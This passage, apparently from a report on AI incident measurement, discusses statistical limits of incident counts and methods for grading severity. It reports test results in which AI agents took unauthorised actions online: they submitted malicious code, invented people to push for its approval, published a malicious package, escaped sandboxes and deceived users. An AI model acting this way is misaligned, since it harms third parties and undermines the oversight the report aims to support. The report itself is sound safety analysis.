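A single database entry can also represent one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three described safety tests, so most of the estimate presumably came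 from the other three, which each covered many people. From 2024 to 2025, entries rose sixfold and estimated cases rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure is a believable estimate of how much more dangerous chatbots became.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating changes in exposure separately from changes in harm per unit of exposure. If both are rising, for example, they class the problem as "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per unit of exposure is falling, they class it as "mitigating". Where no measurements exist, they ask experts for a plausible range, and they give no estimate if the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom. A public status indicator also needs a grey "not known" level, which is more accurate than showing green only because data are missing.

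### Six phases borrowed from public health

Epidemiologists have long had to act on counts that are late, incomplete and affected by how many people get tested. Abraham and colleagues adapted epidemiological methods to AI, aiming to place each type of incident in one of six phases, which is easier than measuring its exact risk.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked |
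| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, and very few for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate, and controls have made little difference |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe for the amount of use |
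| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work |

Their procedure adjusts the raw counts for the delay between an event and its first report, divides them by a measure of exposure and, where public attention to the subject distorts them, removes the part that rises and falls with that attention. Software then assigns each month to a phase based on how high the corrected figure is and whether it has been rising.

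Abraham and colleagues tested this procedure on self-driving car incidents because California has a trustworthy official count of them. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles once a year, or face penalties. The researchers applied the procedure to 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database and compared the result with the phases they got from California's collision reports.

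The two records had little in common. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the official record had up to 22. Their monthly totals were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting didn't produce a significant correlation. The phases agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

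Part of this mismatch was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which placed those months in the first phase, while the official record had collisions in every month and was never in that phase. The two records agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. This is better than the overall rate but still poor, because the months in the database's most common remaining phase were spread almost evenly across all the phases in the official record. The two records also covered slightly different cars, since the database included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas, which had a human supervising.

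Between December 2020 and November 2024, the period with mileage data, the database's incident count stayed roughly flat while cars drove many more miles, so incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues took this as a sign that the incidents were due to more driving rather than growing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate. Even if the rate had fallen, the raw count alone could not have shown it.

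### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues then used the database again without the official figures, reading the reports as someone who knows the industry would. They excluded the Tesla incidents and focused on California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents would mostly depend on the number of miles driven.

Three incidents stood out as turning points. Waymo's first recorded incident, in February 2016, marked the start of the risk in California. An incident in June 2022 showed that its rival Cruise had begun to deploy there too. In October 2023 a Cruise car reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, after which the company left the market. The official data also showed the period between the last two dates to be the riskiest, but the software had failed to find that period from the same incident database.

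This is encouraging, but it was a demonstration, not a blind test. Abraham and colleagues did the reading themselves, and anyone who follows the industry already knew about Cruise's withdrawal. They also acknowledge that they had identified changes in deployment, not in how dangerous each car was.

The assumption that each version is at least as safe as the last is the part that applies least well to AI agents. A new version of a self-driving car's software usually does the same job slightly better, but a new AI model may be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't. In 2026, some of the worst behaviour came from highly capable models. An expert who made this assumption about AI models would have ruled out in advance the change that a status level is meant to detect. Reading individual reports for signs of a new product, company or place of use does carry over to AI agents.

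### Deepfakes, where no official count exists

The second case was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Nobody has to report them, and their total number is unknown. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To approximate exposure, they counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the software platform GitHub had given eight popular deepfake tools. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake".

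Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The corrected signal had already shifted upward in March 2022, and it stayed high for 43 months. The researchers still found this shift when they changed their software's settings. If the shift is real, anyone watching the raw count would have learned of it about a year late.

The finding is hard to check, though. Trying different settings can show whether a result depends on them, but every version used the same news stories and GitHub stars. Stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, which may have little to do with how many fraudsters used it. The final label also required judgement. The full set of rules put the latest period in "endemic, mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic, unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level.

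The self-driving incidents fell into four of the six phases and the deepfakes into two. Abraham and colleagues suggest that fewer phases might give more confidence. This gives some support for a scale with three or four colours instead of six or more.

An informal judgement can quickly be taken for fact. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A public status level would attract at least as much attention, and readers would probably see the colour without the caveats.

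### Rates from a known number of runs

Tests avoid one large problem with incident counts because the tester knows how many runs there were. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval.

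Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, but a second set of 122 runs would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. For AISI's result, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The average also does not show the large difference between models. AISI used seven models and gives enough detail to work out most of the breakdown by model.

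| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% average for "AI agents" depends heavily on how many runs each model got. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the overall rate might have been around 21%, and without Mythos 5 it would have been about 1%.

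These intervals are also too narrow, because the usual formula assumes that the runs are independent, and AISI found that some weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. One agent's plan could therefore affect several runs, and connected runs provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

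### Why a test rate is not a rate for products

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately allowed internet access. It gave the agents a hard task and did not tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Customers get models with those filters on, and few customers ask for a cyberattack. AISI warns that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

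The 1.5% escape rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5 has the same limitation. As described earlier, the model could not complete that task without escaping. This kind of test is becoming more common. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has extended its alignment tests to impossible tasks and to scenarios modelled on real incidents. Test designers choose such situations because models are likely to fail in them, and don't expect them to be common in ordinary use.

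A percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. If 1.5% means 3 escapes in 200 runs, the 95% interval goes from 0.5% to 4.3%. If it means 300 in 20,000, the interval is only 1.3% to 1.7%.

Rates vary greatly with the set-up, even for one model. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of AISI's runs. In a simulation of its own incident that Anthropic built afterwards, it took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened test environments in a fifth to a third of cases. Each figure is correct for its own set-up, but none is a general rate at which Claude models break their limits.

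Comparisons within one test are much more useful. In Anthropic's simulated copy, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action about 30% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5. Because the test was the same, the gap reflects differences between the models. Anthropic is still cautious about it because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

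Even if tests exaggerate how often an agent breaks limits, products can still have many incidents because they run far more often than tests do. If an agent broke a limit in only 0.001% of sessions and people ran 100 million sessions in a quarter, there would be 1,000 incidents.

### When six becomes twelve

Small counts can double by luck. Suppose two quarters have 18 incidents in total, and the risk, exposure and reporting are the same in both. Each incident is then equally likely to fall in either quarter, like the toss of a coin. The probability that the count at least doubles, with 12 or more of the 18 in the second quarter, is 31,180 / 262,144, or about one in eight.

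This probability is one-sided, because it includes only rises. If a fall from twelve to six would have seemed equally notable, the probability is about 0.24. Scientists often require a probability below 0.05 before they treat a change as more than luck. Starting from six, the count would have to reach 15 to meet that standard. The size of the counts matters as much as their ratio. A rise from 60 to 120, also a doubling, would happen by luck less than once in 100,000 times.

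The 0.12 is the probability of seeing such a rise if nothing has changed. People often misread it as the probability that nothing has changed. An assessor who knows that a developer has just released a much more capable model already has grounds to expect more incidents, and can reasonably take the rise more seriously than if they had only the 0.12.

A rise that fails the test can still reflect a real increase in the rate. If the true rate doubled from an average of six incidents a quarter to twelve, the two counts would still fail the 0.05 test more often than not, because they are small. Waiting for statistical proof would miss many real changes, while reacting to every doubling would often raise false alarms, so the thresholds have to balance these risks.

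The more indicators people watch, the more often they will see an unusual rise by chance. If each of ten unrelated indicators has about a one-in-ten chance of such a rise in any quarter, someone who follows all ten should expect about one every quarter even if nothing underlying has changed. People may be tempted to single out that rise and explain it afterwards.

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, but AI incidents tend to cluster. One faulty connection can let many agents out, and one scandal can prompt several companies to search their records. In the simple model, the variance of a count, a measure of how much it fluctuates, equals its average. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance was 12 to 14 times the average in both their datasets. With that much clustering, a jump from six to twelve is even weaker evidence of a change than 0.12 suggests.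 Counting underlying faults instead of individual events removes some of the clustering, but not the part caused by companies searching at the same time.

### When the count is zero

If each run has a probability *p* of an incident, the probability of no incidents in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability is 5% or less when *p* is roughly 3/*n* or more. So after zero incidents in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

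So 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. To support a claim that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a developer would need about three million clean runs under realistic conditions. AISI's other five models had 44 clean runs between them, which by this rule is compatible with a rate of up to 7%. (The table has 8% because its intervals are two-sided.) Mythos 5's 21% is well above that limit, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 3% is below it, so the test gives no good reason to rank Sol below the other five.

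The rule assumes that the testers notice every incident. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If nobody reads the transcripts, the runs provide no evidence of safety, however many there are.

### What a count does establish

Incident reports are still useful, because a single verified incident proves that a type of event can happen. AISI could not estimate a general rate from its test, but it could conclude that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". According to AISI, agents' use of deception to finish a task had until recently been largely theoretical. After July, nobody could reasonably leave such deception off a list of indicators on the grounds that it had never occurred.

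A count of confirmed incidents also sets a minimum for the true number of harms, and Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases this way. The minimum is only reliable if someone has checked the entries and removed duplicates. The count also needs a stated unit. AISI's test produced 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, so the total depends on whether actions or runs are counted.

Incident reports also show how failures happen, which is often more useful than the totals. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, staff instructions in the test environment called for a software package that didn't exist, so Mythos 5 published a malicious one under that name. Any organisation that runs such tests can now check for both problems without knowing how often they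 occur.

Finally, counts can show a trend if detection and disclosure stay the same. Dividing one quarter's count by the previous quarter's makes the two constant factors cancel:

count₂ / count₁ = (exposure₂ × true rate₂) / (exposure₁ × true rate₁)

If staff notice 20% of incidents in both quarters, the ratio of the two quarters' counts gives the proportional change in total incidents, even if nobody knows the figure is 20%. Dividing that ratio by the proportional change in exposure gives the proportional change in the incident rate.

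Detection and disclosure kept changing in 2026, because developers were searching old records for the first time and working out their disclosure procedures as they went. But a developer could create a stable series by searching a random 1% of its transcripts each quarter with the same tool and publishing every incident it finds. If the developer adopts a better tool, it could run both for a few quarters and report the results separately. Such a series would miss most rare events, but a change in it would be much easier to interpret than a change in the number of announcements.

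### The uneventful use that nobody reports

Some people object that incident counts make AI look more dangerous than it is, because nobody writes a report when an agent books the right flight or fixes a bug. If agents complete a billion tasks and cause 1,000 incidents, the public hears about the 1,000. Abraham and colleagues also expect that, without a lot of added context, incident reports will lead people to believe that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

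This criticism of raw counts is correct, and the remedy is to publish exposure next to them. Readers will interpret "one incident per million tasks" very differently from "1,000 incidents". But the objection works best for frequent, limited harms, where a long record of ordinary use is a good guide to what will happen next, and it works badly for rare and severe ones.

If AI agents have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one. During those years the count stays at zero and the number of successful tasks grows, so the record looks better even though the risk hasn't changed. At 95% confidence, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, and even that assumes the systems stay the same, when in fact AI models change.

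Uneventful use also counts as evidence only if something could have gone wrong. A million well-written emails are almost no evidence of how an agent behaves when it has a hard task, an open internet connection and no filters. For the most serious risks, assessors have to rely more on tests that create such conditions, on near misses and on how well the safeguards would work.

AISI's investigation found no real-world harm from its 122 runs, so the episode would add nothing to a count of harms. The malicious code stayed out of the open-source project because a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI says that several of the cases came close to causing harm and that only human vigilance prevented it.

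## Grading severity, stating confidence and combining them with counts

A status level needs a severity grade for each incident as well as a count, because twelve agents that fill in web forms without permission are less worrying than twelve that break into companies. Some existing schemes grade the harm people suffered, while others grade how the agent behaved or what an attacker could do with a weakness.

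### What existing schemes grade

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses the *Harm Taxonomy* to grade the severity of every entry in the AI Incident Database. The taxonomy has 13 kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, with five levels for each, from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model assigns the grades from the reports of each incident.

The scale measures only reported harm. The "negligible" grade includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being graded, so an agent that almost shut down a hospital's network could get the same grades as one that misspelt a patient's name. MIT also warns that the scale misses harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. One incident can cause several kinds of harm, so adding up the categories will count some incidents more than once.

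METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades behaviour in 44 cases where an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The top tiers are for agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the cases within each tier by how hard it would be for a person to do the same thing or discover it.

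Agents both overreached and deceived in 25 of the 44 cases. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. A harm scale could not have shown this, because many of the cases came from tests and probably hurt nobody.

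The log does not reliably show how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 cases from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

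The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It grades jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, whether or not an incident has occurred. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

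| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers get nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
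| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The Forum adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for that rating. Presumably this prevents a useless jailbreak from getting a high rating merely because it is widely known. The draft is open for comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

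A similar draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 ends the scoring if the capability gain is zero. Otherwise it adds four scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4, which assessors can raise but not lower.

Both drafts grade a jailbreak by comparing it with the tools attackers already have, so its grade can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. This method is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can mislead when used to set a status level. If dangerous tools became freely available, jailbreaks would add less to what attackers could already do, and an indicator based on these grades could turn green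 while the total danger rose.

### Grading a near miss

European aviation law grades near misses by what could have happened. The EU's common risk classification scheme addresses the risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome", according to the text on EUR-Lex. Assessors identify the worst likely accident the event could have led to, then judge how close the event came to causing it. Under EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, they do the first step by choosing the most likely type of accident and estimating the potential loss of life from the size of the aircraft and how close it was to populated areas.

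The result is a letter for severity and a digit from 0 to 9, where lower digits mean that less protection remained against an accident. Safety barriers that failed do not count, because they could not have prevented an accident. In the matrix that the training company SASSofia (2022) reproduces, an event in the most severe category, X, is red at 0, 1 or 2, yellow at 3 or 4, and green at 5 or above, so a flight that lands safely can still be graded red.

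Assessors who grade by outcome would rate the malicious code from AISI's test as negligible, but under the aviation method they should grade it much higher. They would ask what the code could have done to the open-source project's users and what was left to stop it, which was only the maintainer's refusal.

| Scheme | What it grades | How it treats a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Actual harm | Negligible, if no harm followed |
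| METR | Behaviour, whether or not it caused harm | Can get a high score |
| Frontier Model Forum | Potential harm from a jailbreak | Grades the technique even if nobody has used it |
| European aviation | Potential harm from an event | Grades the accident that nearly happened |

Potential harm is harder to judge, because an assessor can imagine a way for almost any agent with an internet connection to have caused a catastrophe. The aviation rule limits such speculation by having assessors grade the worst *likely* outcome, which they can judge from a long record of real accidents. Nobody has such a record for AI agents. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft prefers to judge a jailbreak incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access.

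A status scheme should probably publish separate grades for actual and potential harm. If actual harm stays low while potential harm rises, agents may be coming closer to disaster, and a blended grade would hide that.

### How often graders agree

A severity grade isn't much use if it depends on who assigned it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents under five taxonomies. They settled their disagreements, and MIT compared the agreed answers with those of eight language models.

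For the two taxonomies with ordered levels, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The reviewers' agreement was moderate (0.56) on risk levels under the EU AI Act but only fair (0.31) on severity of harm.

The way kappa is calculated may explain part of that low score. In the pilot, each reviewer gave 100 severity grades across ten kinds of harm, and most were presumably Negligible because few incidents cause many kinds of harm. When nearly all the grades are the same, reviewers often agree by chance, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply.

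| Taxonomy | What the grader decides | How the models did with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious each kind of harm was | Several matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers |
| EU AI Act risk level | Which of the Act's risk tiers applies | Four of the eight did worse than chance |
| Cause | When the problem arose and whether anyone intended it | All eight comfortably beat the reviewers' level |
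| Domain | Which of seven broad risks was involved | Most were close to the reviewers' level |
| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower risks was involved | Those that fell short did so by about one incident in ten |

Matching human reviewers on severity is a modest achievement when the reviewers agreed so little with each other. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because MIT checked them against an answer that two people had discussed but checked each human against a single reviewer's answer, which is likely to contain more slips.

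With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies. However, the same model had proposed the revisions after reading the models' mistakes on these ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. MIT plans a larger test, with some incidents set aside for checking.

A model can also give different answers about the same incident from one run to the next. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, and Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time on average. Haiku 4.5 was consistent only 69% of the time, even though it was among the best at matching the reviewers on severity. Rerunning the grading with a model like that could change a status level even if the incidents stayed the same.

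Disagreement about severity matters most near a threshold. If only severe incidents can turn the level red, the choice between moderate and severe for a break-in could decide the colour, while the choice between negligible and minor for a web form has little effect. Two people should independently grade every incident that could change the colour, and the scheme should publish both grades if they still differ after discussion.

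### Confidence as a separate judgement

Intelligence analysts commonly state their confidence in a judgement separately, as high, moderate or low. An analyst can think an attack likely and still have low confidence because the only source is one informant. An AI incident scheme can likewise grade severity and confidence separately. "Severe, low confidence" would mean that the event was grave if it happened as described, but that the evidence is weak.

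The confidence level should depend on where the account comes from, how complete it is and whether anyone independent has checked it. Here is one way to define the levels.

| Confidence | Source | Completeness | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The agent's logs or other original records | No important gaps | A victim or outside evaluator confirms the main facts |
| Moderate | A detailed account from the developer or a victim | Some gaps, but none that would change the grade much | Someone outside has confirmed part of it |
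| Low | A brief summary, a rumour or an anonymous claim | Facts that could change the grade are missing | Nobody has checked |

The weakest of the three should usually be the deciding factor. If nobody outside the developer has seen the logs, assessors cannot know what its account leaves out, however long and precise it is. METR notes that public material often contains very little information about an incident, which makes it harder to grade.

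MIT's tracker displays a "classification confidence" for each incident, which seems to measure how well a label fits the reports. A model can assign high confidence to the label "severe financial loss" even if the news story describing the loss is wrong.

US cyber authorities mix up evidence and severity in their scale for single incidents. In CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, the lowest of seven levels, white, is for an "unsubstantiated or inconsequential event". White can therefore mean that investigators found the event harmless and need to do nothing, or that they could not establish whether it happened and may need to search the logs urgently.

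The same guidelines have a more sensible rule for early uncertainty. Federal agencies must report an incident within an hour of identifying it, using their best estimates, and update the details later. AI assessors could likewise publish a provisional grade marked as low confidence, list the evidence that would settle the grade and set a date for the next review.

### Why not multiply severity by confidence

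Combining severity and confidence into one number can give different situations the same score. Suppose a severe event scores 100 and a moderate one scores 10. If assessors think there is a 20% chance that a reported severe event happened, its combined score would be 100 × 0.2 = 20, the same as two confirmed moderate events.

That is a sensible way to estimate the average harm from hundreds of similar reports. But a status level has to guide action on this one, which was either a severe event or not, and was not two moderate ones. Two confirmed moderate events need their causes fixed, while a possible severe event first needs investigating, and people can't tell from the number 20 which response is needed.

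Low confidence is also different from low probability. A 20% estimate may come from a thorough investigation that found little support for an allegation, or from a guess made because the developer refused to answer questions. If assessors turn low confidence into a small multiplier, a developer that refuses to answer gets a better score than one that hands over its logs.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) criticised a similar shortcut, which was to calculate the risk of terrorism by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. It accepted that the three are useful for breaking down a risk, but concluded that multiplying them is inadequate for terrorism, where they are not independent. Severity and confidence are probably not independent either, since a developer has more reason to withhold evidence about its worst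 incidents.

### An invented quarter

Once each incident has a severity grade and a confidence level, a scheme needs a rule for combining them into one colour. In an invented quarter with 44 incidents, forty are minor, mostly agents that submitted web forms without permission. Three are moderate and well documented. In each, an agent entered another company's computers, and each had a separate cause. The last is potentially severe. A former contractor claims that an agent copied its own model's weights to an outside server, but the developer will not comment and nobody else has seen the logs.

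The simplest rule is that **the worst event sets the level**. If a severe event means red, this quarter is red. The rule is easy to explain, and no number of successful tasks or trivial incidents can lower the level set by a severe event.

If one severe incident is enough to turn the level red, a single unverified claim can do so. The level also depends on how much a developer searches. If 1% of incidents are severe, a developer that finds 40 incidents has a 33% chance of finding at least one severe one, and a developer that finds 80 has a 55% chance. Once the level is red, further severe incidents do not change it.

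### Adding up weighted scores

A **weighted sum** takes everything into account. The best-known official example is the US National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which scores one incident at a time. The OSCE, a European security organisation, describes the method. Assessors choose a response in each of eight categories, and each response has a score. They multiply each score by the category's weight, add the results and take the weighted average, which gives a number between 0 and 100:

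score = (weight₁ × response₁ + … + weight₈ × response₈) / (weight₁ + … + weight₈)

The number then determines a priority, from white for negligible to black for an emergency. The government's public demonstration, NCCIC's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses the real method with notional weights. The example below also uses invented weights and responses, and scores an incident in which an agent enters a company's network during a test and copies passwords.

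| Category | What it covers | Weight | Response score | Weight × response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Effect on the victim's services | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Observed activity | What the intruder did | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Location of observed activity | How close the intruder got to critical systems | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Actor characterisation | What kind of intruder it was | 4 | 50 | 200 |
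| Information impact | What data the victim lost | 5 | 70 | 350 |
| Recoverability | How much time and help the repair needs | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Cross-sector dependency | How much other sectors rely on the victim | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Potential impact | National effect if the victim's services stopped completely | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | | 40 | | 1,550 |

The score is 1,550 / 40 = 38.75. If the victim ran a power grid and the potential impact were 100 instead of 30, the score would rise only to 56.25, a little above the middle of the scale. Potential impact has the largest weight and 100 is its highest possible score, but low scores in other categories still pull the average down.

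CISA, rather than the victim, assesses the actor, the cross-sector dependency and the potential impact. This is well worth copying in an AI scheme, where developers could supply the facts while independent assessors judge how bad the incident could have been.

The formula has no rule for combining several incidents. The security company LIFARS (2018) noted that the system did not account for multiple simultaneous compromises and needed human intervention. According to the OSCE, assessors also consider whether incidents are connected and how to treat a whole campaign.

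Air traffic safety offers a closer model for a quarterly total. EUROCONTROL's *Composite Risk Index Methodology* weights accidents and lesser occurrences by type and severity. The allowed ranges for those weights partly reflect how people perceive the risks, so the index depends partly on judgement, even though air traffic safety has far better data than AI.

In the invented quarter, a minor event counts as 1, a moderate one as 10 and a severe one as 100, so the quarter scores 40 + 30 + 100 = 170. If amber starts at 100 and red at 200, the level is amber. The steps between scores are large because, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, three unwanted web forms would count as much as one theft of a model's weights.

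A weighted sum responds to gradual changes that the worst-event rule ignores, and anyone can recalculate it. But minor events can dominate it. If developers search old transcripts and find another 40 web forms, the total reaches 210 and the level turns red. The opposite problem occurs if assessors multiply the severe event's weight by a 20% confidence, which lowers the original total to 90 and makes the level green.

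### Placing events in a matrix

A **severity-by-frequency matrix** assigns a colour to each combination of severity and frequency. For the invented quarter, a designer might use this one and set the overall level to the highest colour that applies.

| Severity | No more than 1 per quarter | 2 to 20 | More than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Amber | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Amber | Red |
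| Minor | Green | Green | Amber |

The 40 minor events, the three moderate ones and the single severe one each produce an amber rating, so the quarter is amber even though each group calls for a different response.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

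A risk matrix can give the larger of two risks the lower rating. Suppose a matrix classifies a risk as infrequent if it happens less than once a year, and as moderate if it causes between $1 million and $100 million of damage each time. One failure happens 0.9 times a year and costs $90 million each time, averaging $81 million a year. Another happens 1.1 times a year and costs $1.5 million each time, averaging $1.65 million a year. Both are moderate, but only the first is infrequent, so the matrix can colour the first green and the second amber, even though the first costs about 49 times as much per year on average.

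Cox found that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI incidents seem to follow that pattern, since agents submit unwanted forms far more often than they break into companies' systems.

Cox also proved a limit on which cells can be red, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains it for non-mathematicians. If every risk in a red cell must have a larger expected harm (frequency multiplied by harm) than every risk in a green cell, then no cell in the lowest frequency column can be red, even for the worst catastrophes. That column includes events with almost no chance of happening, and some of these have a smaller expected harm than risks in a green cell. The matrix above follows this restriction, which is why its severe event is only amber.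 A designer who wants one severe event to turn the level red cannot also claim that the colours rank expected harm.

The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) says that matrices help people set priorities consistently and keep workshops focused, and that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. For AI incidents, a table showing the number of incidents in each cell would keep most of these advantages without reducing three different problems to one colour.

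### Asking questions in a fixed order

**Gated questions** set a level without adding unlike things. Each answer either determines the next question or settles the level. In Anthropic's jailbreak draft, for example, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring. CISA also ranks software flaws through a sequence of decisions, but the result is an instruction instead of a score. "Attend" means fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

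A short version for AI incidents could have three questions:

1. Did any reported event cause severe harm, or come close to it? If not, go to question 3.
2. Do assessors have at least moderate confidence in the account? If so, the level is red. If not, it is amber and "unresolved", and the developer has 30 days to show the logs to an independent evaluator.
3. Did at least two separate faults lead to moderate incidents? If so, the level is amber. If not, it is green.

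The invented quarter stops at question 2 and is rated amber and unresolved. The next table shows the result each rule would give if new information arrived, with totals for the weighted sums in brackets.

| Rule | Level now | The severe event is confirmed | The severe event proves false | Developers find 40 more minor events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst event | Red | Red | Amber | Red |
| Weighted sum | Amber (170) | Amber (170) | Green (70) | Red (210) |
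| Weighted sum, with severity multiplied by confidence | Green (90) | Amber (170) | Green (70) | Amber (130) |
| Matrix | Amber | Amber | Amber | Amber |
| Gated questions | Amber, unresolved | Red | Amber | Amber, unresolved |

The weighted sum is sensitive to the wrong incidents. It stays amber when an agent has actually copied its model's weights, but turns red when developers find more incidents involving web forms. Different scoring weights would change this, but the result would then depend on those weights, and few readers would examine them. The matrix never changes colour.

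Gated questions give the most sensible results here, partly because they were written with such a case in mind. The contractor's claim prompts an investigation, and the level turns red only if the claim holds up. Gated questions also remove the advantage of staying silent, provided the level turns red when a developer refuses to show its logs by the deadline. Without that rule, a developer could keep the level at amber indefinitely by not cooperating.

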